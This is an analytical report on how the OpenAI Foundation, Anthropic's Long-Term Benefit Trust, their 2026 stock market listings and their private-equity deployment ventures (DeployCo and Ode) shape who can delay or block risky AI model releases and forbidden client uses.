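Under the Foundation's agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, members of one of its committees must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. California must also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either organisation's headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives his office time to go to court, but no power to forbid the step. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing.

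The attorneys general can also sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their charitable duties. In principle, this could include allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. A court would probably hesitate to overrule the committee on a technical judgement, so a suit would be more likely to succeed if the directors had ignored warnings or never met to discuss them. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

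Shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, a stake now worth about $25 billion, can sue over the company's failure to balance its duties. It is unclear whether this threshold applies to a suit over the mission-only rule, because that rule comes from OpenAI's charter, not the statutory duty to balance. Members of the public cannot bring such suits, even though the mission is supposed to benefit all of humanity.

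Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, asked a federal court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Because the case was decided on timing, it did not settle whether a donor has standing, the legal right to bring such a claim. A donor who sued promptly over a future breach might get further, but would first have to persuade a court that enforcement isn't a matter for the attorneys general alone.

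### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and plans to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Companies often adopt a new charter when they list. If OpenAI's new charter weakened the Class N stock, the Foundation would have to approve it and give California notice first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the stock and the committee's contract will survive the listing. The Foundation's rights last as long as it holds the stock, so a listing wouldn't end them automatically. The danger is that nine directors who also want the listing to succeed might agree to trade away some of those rights.

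A listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue. They would need $2 million of shares, instead of $25 billion, to claim that the board had struck the wrong balance. A charity worried about safety could afford that, and so could a fund that thought the board was too cautious.

Going public would probably increase commercial pressure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 that revenue would be the most important business metric as the company prepared to go public. He also told them to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". Once the shares trade daily, the directors will see within minutes what investors think of a blocked release.

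But a public market would let the Foundation reduce its conflict of interest. Its control depends on the Class N stock, so it could sell ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors. If it sold three quarters of them, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $7 billion instead of $27.6 billion. It would have to sell slowly to avoid pushing down the price, and it would miss any later gains on the shares it sold. Other shareholders could also remove a director the Foundation supports more easily, since they would need about 71% of the shares held by others instead of 86%. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because the committee that can block a release would have much less of the Foundation's money at risk, and particularly as the Foundation would still choose the removed director's replacement.

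## Anthropic's trust: control without shares in the profits

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single Anthropic share, which carries no right to profits but elects four of the company's seven directors. Blocking a release could cost the OpenAI Foundation tens of billions of dollars, but it would cost the trust nothing, so the trustees can judge a dangerous model without worrying about the trust's own wealth. However, they can't stop a release themselves, and since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, another special share has given the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

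### The 2023 design

The directors of a PBC may weigh the public's interests, but they aren't accountable to the public. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this gap was especially serious for AI, which could harm people who never deal with the company. Unlike customers, those people can't demand a lower price for a risky product. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to be chosen by people with no financial stake in the company.

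The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. It has five voting trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in the company. Morley and colleagues explain that a Delaware trust institution serves as an additional trustee with narrow administrative powers, so that Delaware's law and courts apply.

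Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later. The trustees elect their own successors, but must first consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year, so a trustee who loses the others' confidence can lose the seat within months.

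The trust was meant to gain power over Anthropic's board in stages, electing one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased this in because it thought young firms work best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design. The board has since grown to seven seats.

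The trust also receives advance notice of certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors or replace them, but the trustees can't veto the step. Selling customers access to a new Claude model may not count as transferring it, so the trustees might have to ask about an ordinary release.

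Anthropic expected the trust to deal with rare and serious questions, such as whether the company's leaders had enough reason to test a future model for catastrophic risks before trying to reach the market first. It did not expect the trust to interfere in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. The filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock.

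| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, which the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose | None |
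| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock carries no general vote, unlike OpenAI's stock of the same name, which gives the OpenAI Foundation its control. Its holders include business partners and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which has 846.8 million of the shares, or roughly a twentieth of the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price of $83, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion.

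According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the number of votes an employee gets through Class E stock depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares that employee has pledged to charity. This gives the most votes to employees who will keep less of any rise in the share price, though they may still care a great deal about how much their chosen charities receive.

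### How the founders use their 50.1%

Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven can decide how to cast its 50.1% of the votes. That is enough to elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose, and to pass or defeat any shareholder proposal that needs a simple majority.

If there is no majority among the founders, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of Founder LLC's votes are too, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. A deadlock lets ordinary investors decide something they normally wouldn't, so the founders have a good reason to compromise.

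The founders also vote their own Class A shares. At the end of September 2026 each held between 241 and 245 million, counting some options, for a total of about 1.7 billion, or roughly an eighth of the company. Their 50.1% does not depend on these holdings, and selling more shares to the public doesn't dilute it. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say. The remaining 2% would be nearly 5 million shares, worth about $400 million at the listing price.

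The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders control its full 50.1% vote, so if four founders leave, two of the remaining three can decide how to cast it. Once the share ends, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer might therefore need several annual meetings to replace the shareholder-elected directors, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

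Outside investors have lost the power to elect their own director. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its later investors so that they would always have a director of their own. Shortly before the listing, holders of preferred shares still elected that director, Yasmin Razavi. The founders, with their 50.1%, now decide who fills every seat the trust doesn't.

### The trust wants to stop a release

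If Anthropic's managers planned to release a model that the trustees thought was unsafe, the trust couldn't forbid the release. The prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

But the trustees can ask the company for the model's safety tests and take their concerns to the four directors they elected. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three directors and have the board order the managers to hold the model back. The same four could replace the chief executive. The founders can't use their 50.1% to stop this, because shareholders don't vote on releases and the founders can't remove the trust's directors.

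But if one of the four thinks the model is safe enough, the release goes ahead by the same margin. The trustees can't order that director to vote their way. They can remove the director and elect someone else, but the new director would need time to study the evidence, and six weeks may not be enough. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October.

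That vacancy left the board with three directors from the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Razavi. The trust has a majority only when it has filled all its seats. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a release and the other three to go ahead, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of release.

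The trust may not have equal control over all four seats either. In his summary, thezvi calls one of them "trickier" but doesn't give details. Because the majority is only one seat, a condition on any of the four could matter a great deal.

The trust takes little legal risk by opposing a release. As a shareholder, it isn't liable for Anthropic's debts. It would count as a controlling stockholder under Delaware's 2025 rules because it can elect most of the board, but it is hard to imagine how a trust with no claim on profits could enrich itself through a deal. The company and some long-standing shareholders can also sue to enforce the trust's purpose, which is a more realistic threat. The trustees have to make sure Anthropic balances shareholders' financial interests with everyone else's, so shareholders might have a case if the trustees tried to block every profitable model.

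The practical risk is larger because Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, if the trustees tried to replace a popular founder. The trust would lose no money if they left, but it would oversee a much less important company.

### Shareholders want to remove the trust

If a group of investment funds wanted to abolish the trust after a year of safety delays, the public's votes would not be enough to pass even an ordinary resolution, because all the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes. Many of those shares may also belong to people who rarely vote. Anthropic aimed to sell about a fifth of the offering to individual investors, well above the usual 5% to 10%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

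The funds could try to persuade the founders to join them, but any charter change first needs a board resolution, which the trust's four directors can refuse. Delaware law would also normally give the holder of the Class T share a separate vote on any change that harmed it. Under the September 2026 charter, turning Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* interprets an earlier version of the charter in much the same way, but says the result "seems crazy" and suspects a misunderstanding.

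The way around the trustees appears to be a provision in the trust agreement that lets a supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in 2023, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic wanted a way out if an experimental arrangement went wrong, but wanted it to become harder to use as its models became more powerful.

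The reported threshold is 85%, up from 75%, but both figures call for caution. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the article by Morley and colleagues gives a number. In the September charter, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the trust, and presumed that this power was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

If the threshold is 85% and applies to the general vote, the founders have a veto over removing the trust, because all the Class A shares together would fall 35.1 percentage points short. With the founders' 50.1% in favour, removal would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. At a 75% threshold, it would need only about half of the Class A votes. A vote that ignored Class F and counted Class N would instead give a lot of weight to Amazon and Google.

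Before the listing, some commentators worried about that. They also imagined an activist investor buying enough shares to overrule the trustees, putting in managers more interested in profit, and selling the shares once the price rose. One suggestion was to give each investor votes equal to the square root of their number of shares. A company with a million shares would then have 1,000 votes, while a thousand employees with 1,000 shares each would have nearly 32,000 between them.

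Anthropic has given employees a separate vote through Class E, but this may make the trust easier to remove. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the funds' views hardly matter, and the people best placed to remove the trust are those it most needs to be able to restrain. Employees would still have to agree, and many Class E voters might refuse to weaken a safety body, though OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board.

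The Standard reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit even if the trust lost its Class T stock to someone not bound by the company's mission. But those provisions would restrain the directors much less than the trust can, because the legal test for directors of a public benefit corporation is so lenient.

### A business partner objects to a safety delay

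Amazon and Google, Anthropic's best-known business partners, both hold its Class N stock. Court documents in early 2025 put Google's stake at about 14%, with a ceiling of 15%. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Later funding rounds have changed both companies' percentages. Augment, which holds Anthropic shares, also cites a report that increases in the value of these stakes produced roughly half of both companies' recent AI profit gains. Amazon and Google therefore have a strong interest in Anthropic's share price.

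Anthropic originally planned to offer 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78, but it and its founders finally sold more, at $83. At the listing, it also sold $26 billion of Class N stock privately, at the same price, to more partners: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip maker TSMC. They bought about 313 million shares, or 2.3% of those outstanding. The buyers did not have to sign the usual lock-up agreements with the banks, though American securities law normally makes buyers of unregistered shares wait some months before selling them on the open market.

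Class N holders can't vote on directors, ordinary mergers or shareholder proposals. They can vote when Delaware law requires it, mainly on charter changes that would harm the special rights of their class. If Google sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain ordinary votes. The sale would not reduce the founders' voting power, since Class A shares would still carry 49.9% of the vote in total.

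If the trust's four directors voted to delay a model for three months and Google objected, Google would have no vote that could change the board's decision. It could try to persuade Dario Amodei, who has one vote on the board, or sue the directors, though it would probably lose if they had studied the risk properly. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.

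Google's contracts give it more influence than its shares do. Kommersant's *Anthropic заявила о планах привлечь до $90 млрд на IPO* reports that Anthropic lists its reliance on a few computing suppliers, namely Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among its main risks. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would probably break its contract and lose a huge customer. But it could decline to provide extra capacity or ask a higher price at renewal, and Anthropic's directors would know this without Google having to tell them.

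Anthropic's bills also put pressure on it, even if no supplier makes a threat. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and related infrastructure. Much of this is due whether or not Anthropic uses the computing. A company that has just raised tens of billions of dollars can afford to delay one model by three months, but it might not be able to afford to stop all new releases for a few years.

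In the comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, one reader argued that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust over a pause lasting months or years, because otherwise they would not have invested. Others replied that investors often accept a chance of losing everything if the expected return is high, or that the two companies might have thought such a pause unlikely. The replies explain the investments more convincingly, but the first reader may still be right about who would prevail in a long pause, because Anthropic would need its suppliers' patience to survive one.

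Anthropic depends less on a single computing supplier than OpenAI did in 2023, when Microsoft supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing. If Google refused to supply more, Anthropic could ask Amazon or Microsoft. The three companies' machines differ, so moving work between them takes time and money, but no single partner can easily obstruct the whole company.

### Empty seats and missing expertise

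The trust has often been short of trustees. Matheny and Christiano had left by April 2024, but the trust did not add another trustee until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, one seat was empty and only Shah remained of the original five. The other trustees were Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

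The trust was also slow to fill board seats. According to a passage quoted under the 2024 forum post, it was to elect two of the five directors from July 2024. Its second director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined in May 2025.

In the trust's defence, suitable candidates are hard to find. They need to understand the subject, be willing to give up any financial interest in Anthropic, and be able to stand up to its founders. A hasty choice could do more damage than a gap, and the trust did add Bernanke and Stubbs in the five months before the filing. That is a fair excuse for an empty trustee's seat, since the other trustees can carry on, but a much weaker one for the empty board seat, which left the trust without its majority among the sitting directors.

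thezvi makes a related criticism, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. None of the four trustees made their name in AI research. The same is true of the trust's three directors: Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They have run large organisations and are probably good at questioning managers. But if Anthropic's researchers wrongly told them a model was safe, it is not obvious that any of them could tell. The trust can ask the company for resources, and could use them well by paying independent experts to test important models.

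### The unpublished agreements

In early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, to which the trust was apparently a party, was public. According to loops, the voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. The post called on Anthropic to publish both documents and suggested that the company might do so as part of the listing.

Anthropic and its lawyers described the trust's main features in 2023, which is more than most companies publish about their private agreements with shareholders. But Anthropic presents the trust as a protection for the public, and the public can't judge that protection without knowing the exact size of the vote needed to remove it. Publishing that number seems unlikely to reveal a commercial secret.

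### The founders' added power

The founders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the supervoting power was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from their own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

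Special voting shares are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns may reassure investors, but they don't show that founders with special votes make safer decisions.

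The founders' power protects the trust from investors. Without the Class F share, a buyer with enough money could elect three directors and might eventually gather the votes to remove the trust. But the founders also run the company, so the trust might need to stop their plans. They have pledged most of their shares to charity, but they may still want to beat rival AI companies. The share therefore makes the trust more dependent on the founders' goodwill, which seems a reasonable exchange for protection from a hostile buyer while the founders and trustees agree, but a bad one if they come to disagree about a dangerous model.

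The trust's power has also given the founders an advantage. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating and governance committee to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She can't choose the trust's directors, but the exemption would make more sense if Anthropic used it to give the trust more influence.

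### Evidence that the trust has acted

The trust's best-documented activity is appointing directors. When the trust appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Kreps resigned the next month, leaving the trust's appointees with half of the occupied seats. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answers "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority, as Anthropic promised it would.

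Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's new safety and risk committee, which gives them a regular reason to ask about dangerous models before a release. It is less clear whether they can stop a release on their own authority, as the OpenAI Foundation's committee can.

Trustees also reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking abilities, in the spring of 2026, but the evidence is thin. The trust doesn't have to make public filings and has not published a record of its advice. Anthropic's managers also had their own reasons to be careful with the model. They have kept similar limits on its successor, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 only to organisations that pass its checks.

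If the account is true, the trustees gave good advice and the managers were willing to follow it. That would be useful, since private advice before a decision may often achieve more than a public fight afterwards. But the account would not show what happens when the managers refuse. At OpenAI, the chair of the safety committee has at least testified in court that the committee formally asked for two delays. Anthropic's trust could provide better evidence by publishing each year how often it asked about a planned release and whether the company changed anything as a result.

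## Deployment ventures with private equity firms

Anthropic's trustees may have a say in which models the company releases, but a released model can also do harm through how a bank or hospital uses it. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a company with investment firms to install its models in other businesses. OpenAI kept control of its venture and reportedly promised the investors a minimum return. Anthropic seems to have taken a minority stake in a venture that its partners could run without its agreement.

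Many of the investors are private equity firms, which buy companies, try to make them more valuable and then sell them. They can encourage the companies they own to become customers. OpenAI (2026) says its venture's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. The market for services is large, because *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies spend about six dollars on services for every dollar on software.

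Both ventures send engineers to work inside a client's business. OpenAI's engineers already did this for BBVA, a Spanish bank that has also invested in the new OpenAI venture. One engineer helped the bank raise the accuracy of a credit-risk tool from under 60% to 80%, partly by having some AI agents check the work of others, according to 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

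### OpenAI's majority and the guaranteed return

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, on 11 May with more than $4 billion and 19 partners led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI names 15 of the partners on its website, and Advent International's *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence* also lists Thrive. OpenAI says it owns a majority of DeployCo and controls it.

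The deal valued DeployCo at $10 billion before the new investment, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*. If outside investors supplied $4 billion and OpenAI owns the rest, the investors hold about 29% and OpenAI about 71%.

Reports differ on how much OpenAI itself put in. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* gives $500 million with an option to add up to $1.5 billion, which could mean $2 billion in total. Banker's *OpenAI залага 1.5 млрд. долара в корпоративния AI с ново дружество DeployCo* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times, and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) both give an initial $500 million with an option to add another $1 billion, so the maximum is most likely $1.5 billion.

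OpenAI also reportedly has super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. With 71% of the shares, it doesn't need them for a majority of the votes, but they would help it keep one if DeployCo later issued many new shares, for example to buy consultancies. If each of OpenAI's shares had ten votes and everyone else's had one, OpenAI would keep its majority with just over 9% of the shares. OpenAI has not published how many votes its shares actually carry.

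#### Who owes the 17.5%

Axios reports that the investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits, but doesn't say who owes the guarantee. Banker and The Next Web both say OpenAI owes it. The Next Web cites a story based on Reuters, and The Decoder writes that Reuters couldn't independently confirm the Financial Times' report of the guarantee, so the two accounts may have the same origin. OpenAI doesn't mention a guarantee in its announcement, and nobody seems to have published the contract.

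OpenAI probably owes the money itself, so the investors could claim against all its assets. If only DeployCo owed it, OpenAI could lose its stake in DeployCo but would not have to make up a shortfall. In either case, the OpenAI Foundation risks only the value of its shares.

A return of 17.5% a year on $4 billion is $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years without compounding. With annual compounding, the $4 billion grows to $8.96 billion, a return of about $5 billion. Both calculations assume that the investors pay in the full amount on the first day. The Next Web describes the money as arriving over the five years. If it arrived in five equal payments at the start of each year, the return without compounding would be $2.1 billion.

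OpenAI would pay only if the investors earned less from DeployCo than the guaranteed minimum, and it would then owe the difference. If the full $4 billion were invested from the start and DeployCo paid no dividends, DeployCo would have to be worth about $26 billion after five years to cover the simple return. If it were still worth $14 billion, OpenAI would owe $3.5 billion.

#### How the promise could encourage sales

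If DeployCo turned away several large customers for safety reasons and its value fell by $100 million, OpenAI would normally bear about $71 million of the loss and the investors $29 million. But if DeployCo were already on course to miss the guaranteed minimum, OpenAI would have to compensate the investors and would bear the whole $100 million. The temptation to accept doubtful customers would probably be greatest in the fifth year, when the shortfall would be clear and OpenAI would have little time left to close it.

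The cap on investors' profits could have a similar effect if DeployCo did very well. Once the investors reached the cap, OpenAI would presumably keep any further gain, so it would bear the full cost of a refusal. The cap is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's argument that the investors would capture more than usual from a spectacular success. The level of the cap is not public.

Even $5 billion is manageable for OpenAI, which raised $11 billion in November 2026. The guarantee is unlikely to determine whether OpenAI releases a major model. It could have more influence on which customers DeployCo accepts and how quickly its engineers finish testing, and the Foundation's safety committee may never hear about those decisions. The guarantee does have one advantage for safety, because investors who will receive their minimum anyway have less reason to fight OpenAI when it refuses a customer.

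OpenAI could presumably have borrowed at much less than 17.5%, so it seems to be paying for access to customers as well. The Next Web writes that the private equity firms agreed to make their companies available as "a captive enterprise customer base", and expects accounting and securities regulators to take an interest eventually because the investors' stake resembles a loan.

There is little evidence yet on whether DeployCo will earn enough to cover the guarantee. DeployCo first agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, and OpenAI later added another firm, Northslope. 赵 reports that DeployCo had hundreds of engineers at the end of July 2026 but was still choosing its first clients. It planned to prioritise companies that had long worked with OpenAI.

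### Anthropic's stake in Ode

Anthropic announced its venture, with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs as founding partners, a week before OpenAI announced its own. The venture is intended to serve mid-sized organisations such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026). The partners' joint press release, GIC's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, and Goldman Sachs* (2026), describes the venture as "a standalone entity" with Anthropic staff working inside its team.

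The investors committed about $1.5 billion, according to Lichtenberg, who cites the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web reports that the three principal investors put in $300 million each, but doesn't identify which three of the four founders they are. They are probably Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, because those three presented the company under its permanent name in July and listed Goldman Sachs among the other investors.

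If that is right, and if each partner's shares are proportional to the money it invested, Anthropic holds about 20%. This is an estimate, because the partners have not published the shareholdings. Anthropic might have received extra shares for its engineers or its name, and it might have special voting rights.

With 20% of the votes, Anthropic alone could not block a decision that needed a simple or two-thirds majority. Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would have 40% between them, and the remaining investors another 40%. To stop a particular project, Anthropic would need a consent right or the right to appoint most of the directors. No report mentions a guaranteed return for its partners. Without one, Anthropic can lose its investment but doesn't have to cover anyone else's losses.

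The venture took the name Ode with Anthropic on 15 July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced that Chris Taylor was its chief executive and Eddie Siegel its chief technology officer. The two had founded Fractional AI, a services firm that the venture bought in May. The announcement doesn't name Ode's directors, and the partners don't seem to have named them elsewhere, so it is unclear how many board seats Anthropic has, if any.

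In August, Ode bought a second consultancy, Casper Studios, for an undisclosed price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios*). Ode meant the purchase to improve its ability to connect Claude to the software its clients already use (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*).

Anthropic keeps in-house some deployment projects that fit its mission, rather than handing them to Ode, according to Financial Express' *What is Ode with Anthropic?* (2026). That would let it supervise the most sensitive work directly, though the article doesn't explain how Anthropic chooses those projects.

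### Control through the model licence

A developer doesn't need shares in a venture to restrict how the venture uses the developer's model. DeployCo and Ode install models that other companies built, and they need a licence to use them. The licence normally requires the customer to follow the developer's usage policy, which lists prohibited uses. If the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, the developer can also cut off access.

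Anthropic has this kind of power over large consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, which install Claude for their own clients. Ode was due to join the same partner programme. Its licence may well be more generous than theirs, since investors committing $1.5 billion would want assurance that Anthropic won't suddenly withdraw the model. Neither Ode's licence nor DeployCo's is public, so outsiders can't tell how much notice each developer must give before ending access, or whether it would owe damages.

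A licence that protected safety well would let the developer change its usage policy when it discovers a new danger, and suspend access immediately if it suspects a serious breach. It would also require the venture to put the same restrictions in its client contracts, because otherwise the venture might owe a client compensation for obeying the developer.

These powers work only if the developer notices the forbidden use. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That share of its $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of the year would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI labs that trained their own models on Claude's answers. A developer can therefore continue to earn a lot of money from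 uses that its policy forbids.

Forbidden uses should be easier to notice in these ventures than among ordinary customers, because the developer's own engineers work on the projects and can see what a client is asking for before the system goes live. But the engineers also have a professional interest in finishing the project, so they need someone outside the team to report concerns to.

### A client wants a forbidden use

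Suppose a health insurer wants an AI model to reject claims for treatment without a person checking its decisions. In this example, both developers' usage policies forbid that. The insurer belongs to a private equity firm that has also invested in the venture. The project would earn the venture $10 million in profit and the developer $5 million in fees for its model.

DeployCo's managers can turn the project down as an ordinary business decision. If they want to accept it, OpenAI can overrule them as the controlling owner or use the licence to stop the project from using its model. The private equity firm could sue OpenAI for using its control to harm the other owners. The firm would probably lose if OpenAI applied the same policy to every customer, particularly if the firm knew about the policy when it invested.

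Ode's managers can also refuse, but Anthropic may not be able to make them do so. Anthropic can refuse the use of Claude and withdraw its engineers. Ode could then look for another model, because it uses Claude first but not exclusively, according to Financial Express. It would need a rival developer that allowed the use, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without asking the developer.

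The table shows what the refusal would cost each developer, with OpenAI's stake at 71% and Anthropic's at 20%. The costs are calculated as if each dollar of profit added a dollar to the venture's value.

| What happens | Loss through the developer's stake | Loss of model fees | Does the venture build the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI refuses; DeployCo's investors are between their minimum and their cap | $7.1 million | $5 million | No |
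| OpenAI refuses; DeployCo is below the minimum and OpenAI owes the guarantee | $10 million | $5 million | No |
| Anthropic refuses; Ode drops the project | $2 million | $5 million | No |
| Anthropic refuses; Ode uses another model | None | $5 million | Yes |

If Ode used another model for a project Anthropic had refused to support, Anthropic would still be entitled to a fifth of the profit. Anthropic could have prevented this by getting its partners to agree that Ode would never use any model for something Anthropic forbids with Claude. It was well placed to ask for this in May, when the partners wanted its engineers and its name, but it is not publicly known whether it did. Without such a term, Anthropic could still threaten to take its name off the company.

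The wider commercial cost of a refusal could be larger than the sums in the table. An annoyed private equity firm might encourage its other companies to buy from a rival. Goldman Sachs, which Axios identifies as the only investor in both ventures, also helped underwrite Anthropic's stock market listing, so Anthropic has reason to stay on good terms with it. But the private equity firms need good models too, so a single refused project seems unlikely to end the relationship.

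In either case the insurer can hire a different consultancy, so neither developer can prevent the system from being built. Each can only keep its own model and staff out of the project, and a licence lets it do that nearly as well as a majority stake would. OpenAI's majority also lets it stop DeployCo from taking the project with another company's model, and replace managers who keep proposing such projects. That power is useful, but OpenAI may have taken on a guarantee worth billions of dollars to keep it while raising money.

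### Whether the parents' safety duties bind the ventures

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the duty to balance profit against the public interest as a duty of Anthropic, PBC. Anthropic's directors therefore have to consider the public interest when they decide how to license Claude to Ode or how to vote Anthropic's shares in it. But Ode's directors don't acquire that duty just because Anthropic is a shareholder, and Anthropic's trust doesn't elect them.

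Ode could have adopted a similar duty in its founding documents, but Hellman & Friedman's announcement suggests that it did not, because it describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and Ode only as an AI services company. If so, the duties of Ode's directors depend on whether it is an ordinary corporation or an LLC, which the partners don't seem to have disclosed.

DeployCo is more closely connected to its parent's safety rules. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee also oversees the companies OpenAI controls, and OpenAI says DeployCo is one of them. The committee could therefore reasonably ask DeployCo for information about a risky project.

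It is less clear that the committee could stop one. DeployCo mostly installs models that OpenAI has already released, and the committee's strongest published power is over releases. But installing a model can create a new danger, for example when engineers let it change patients' records or send a bank's payments. The committee could argue that giving a model such access is a safety decision by OpenAI, since OpenAI says DeployCo will operate "as an extension of OpenAI". That argument would be harder to make about a more independent company, such as Ode.

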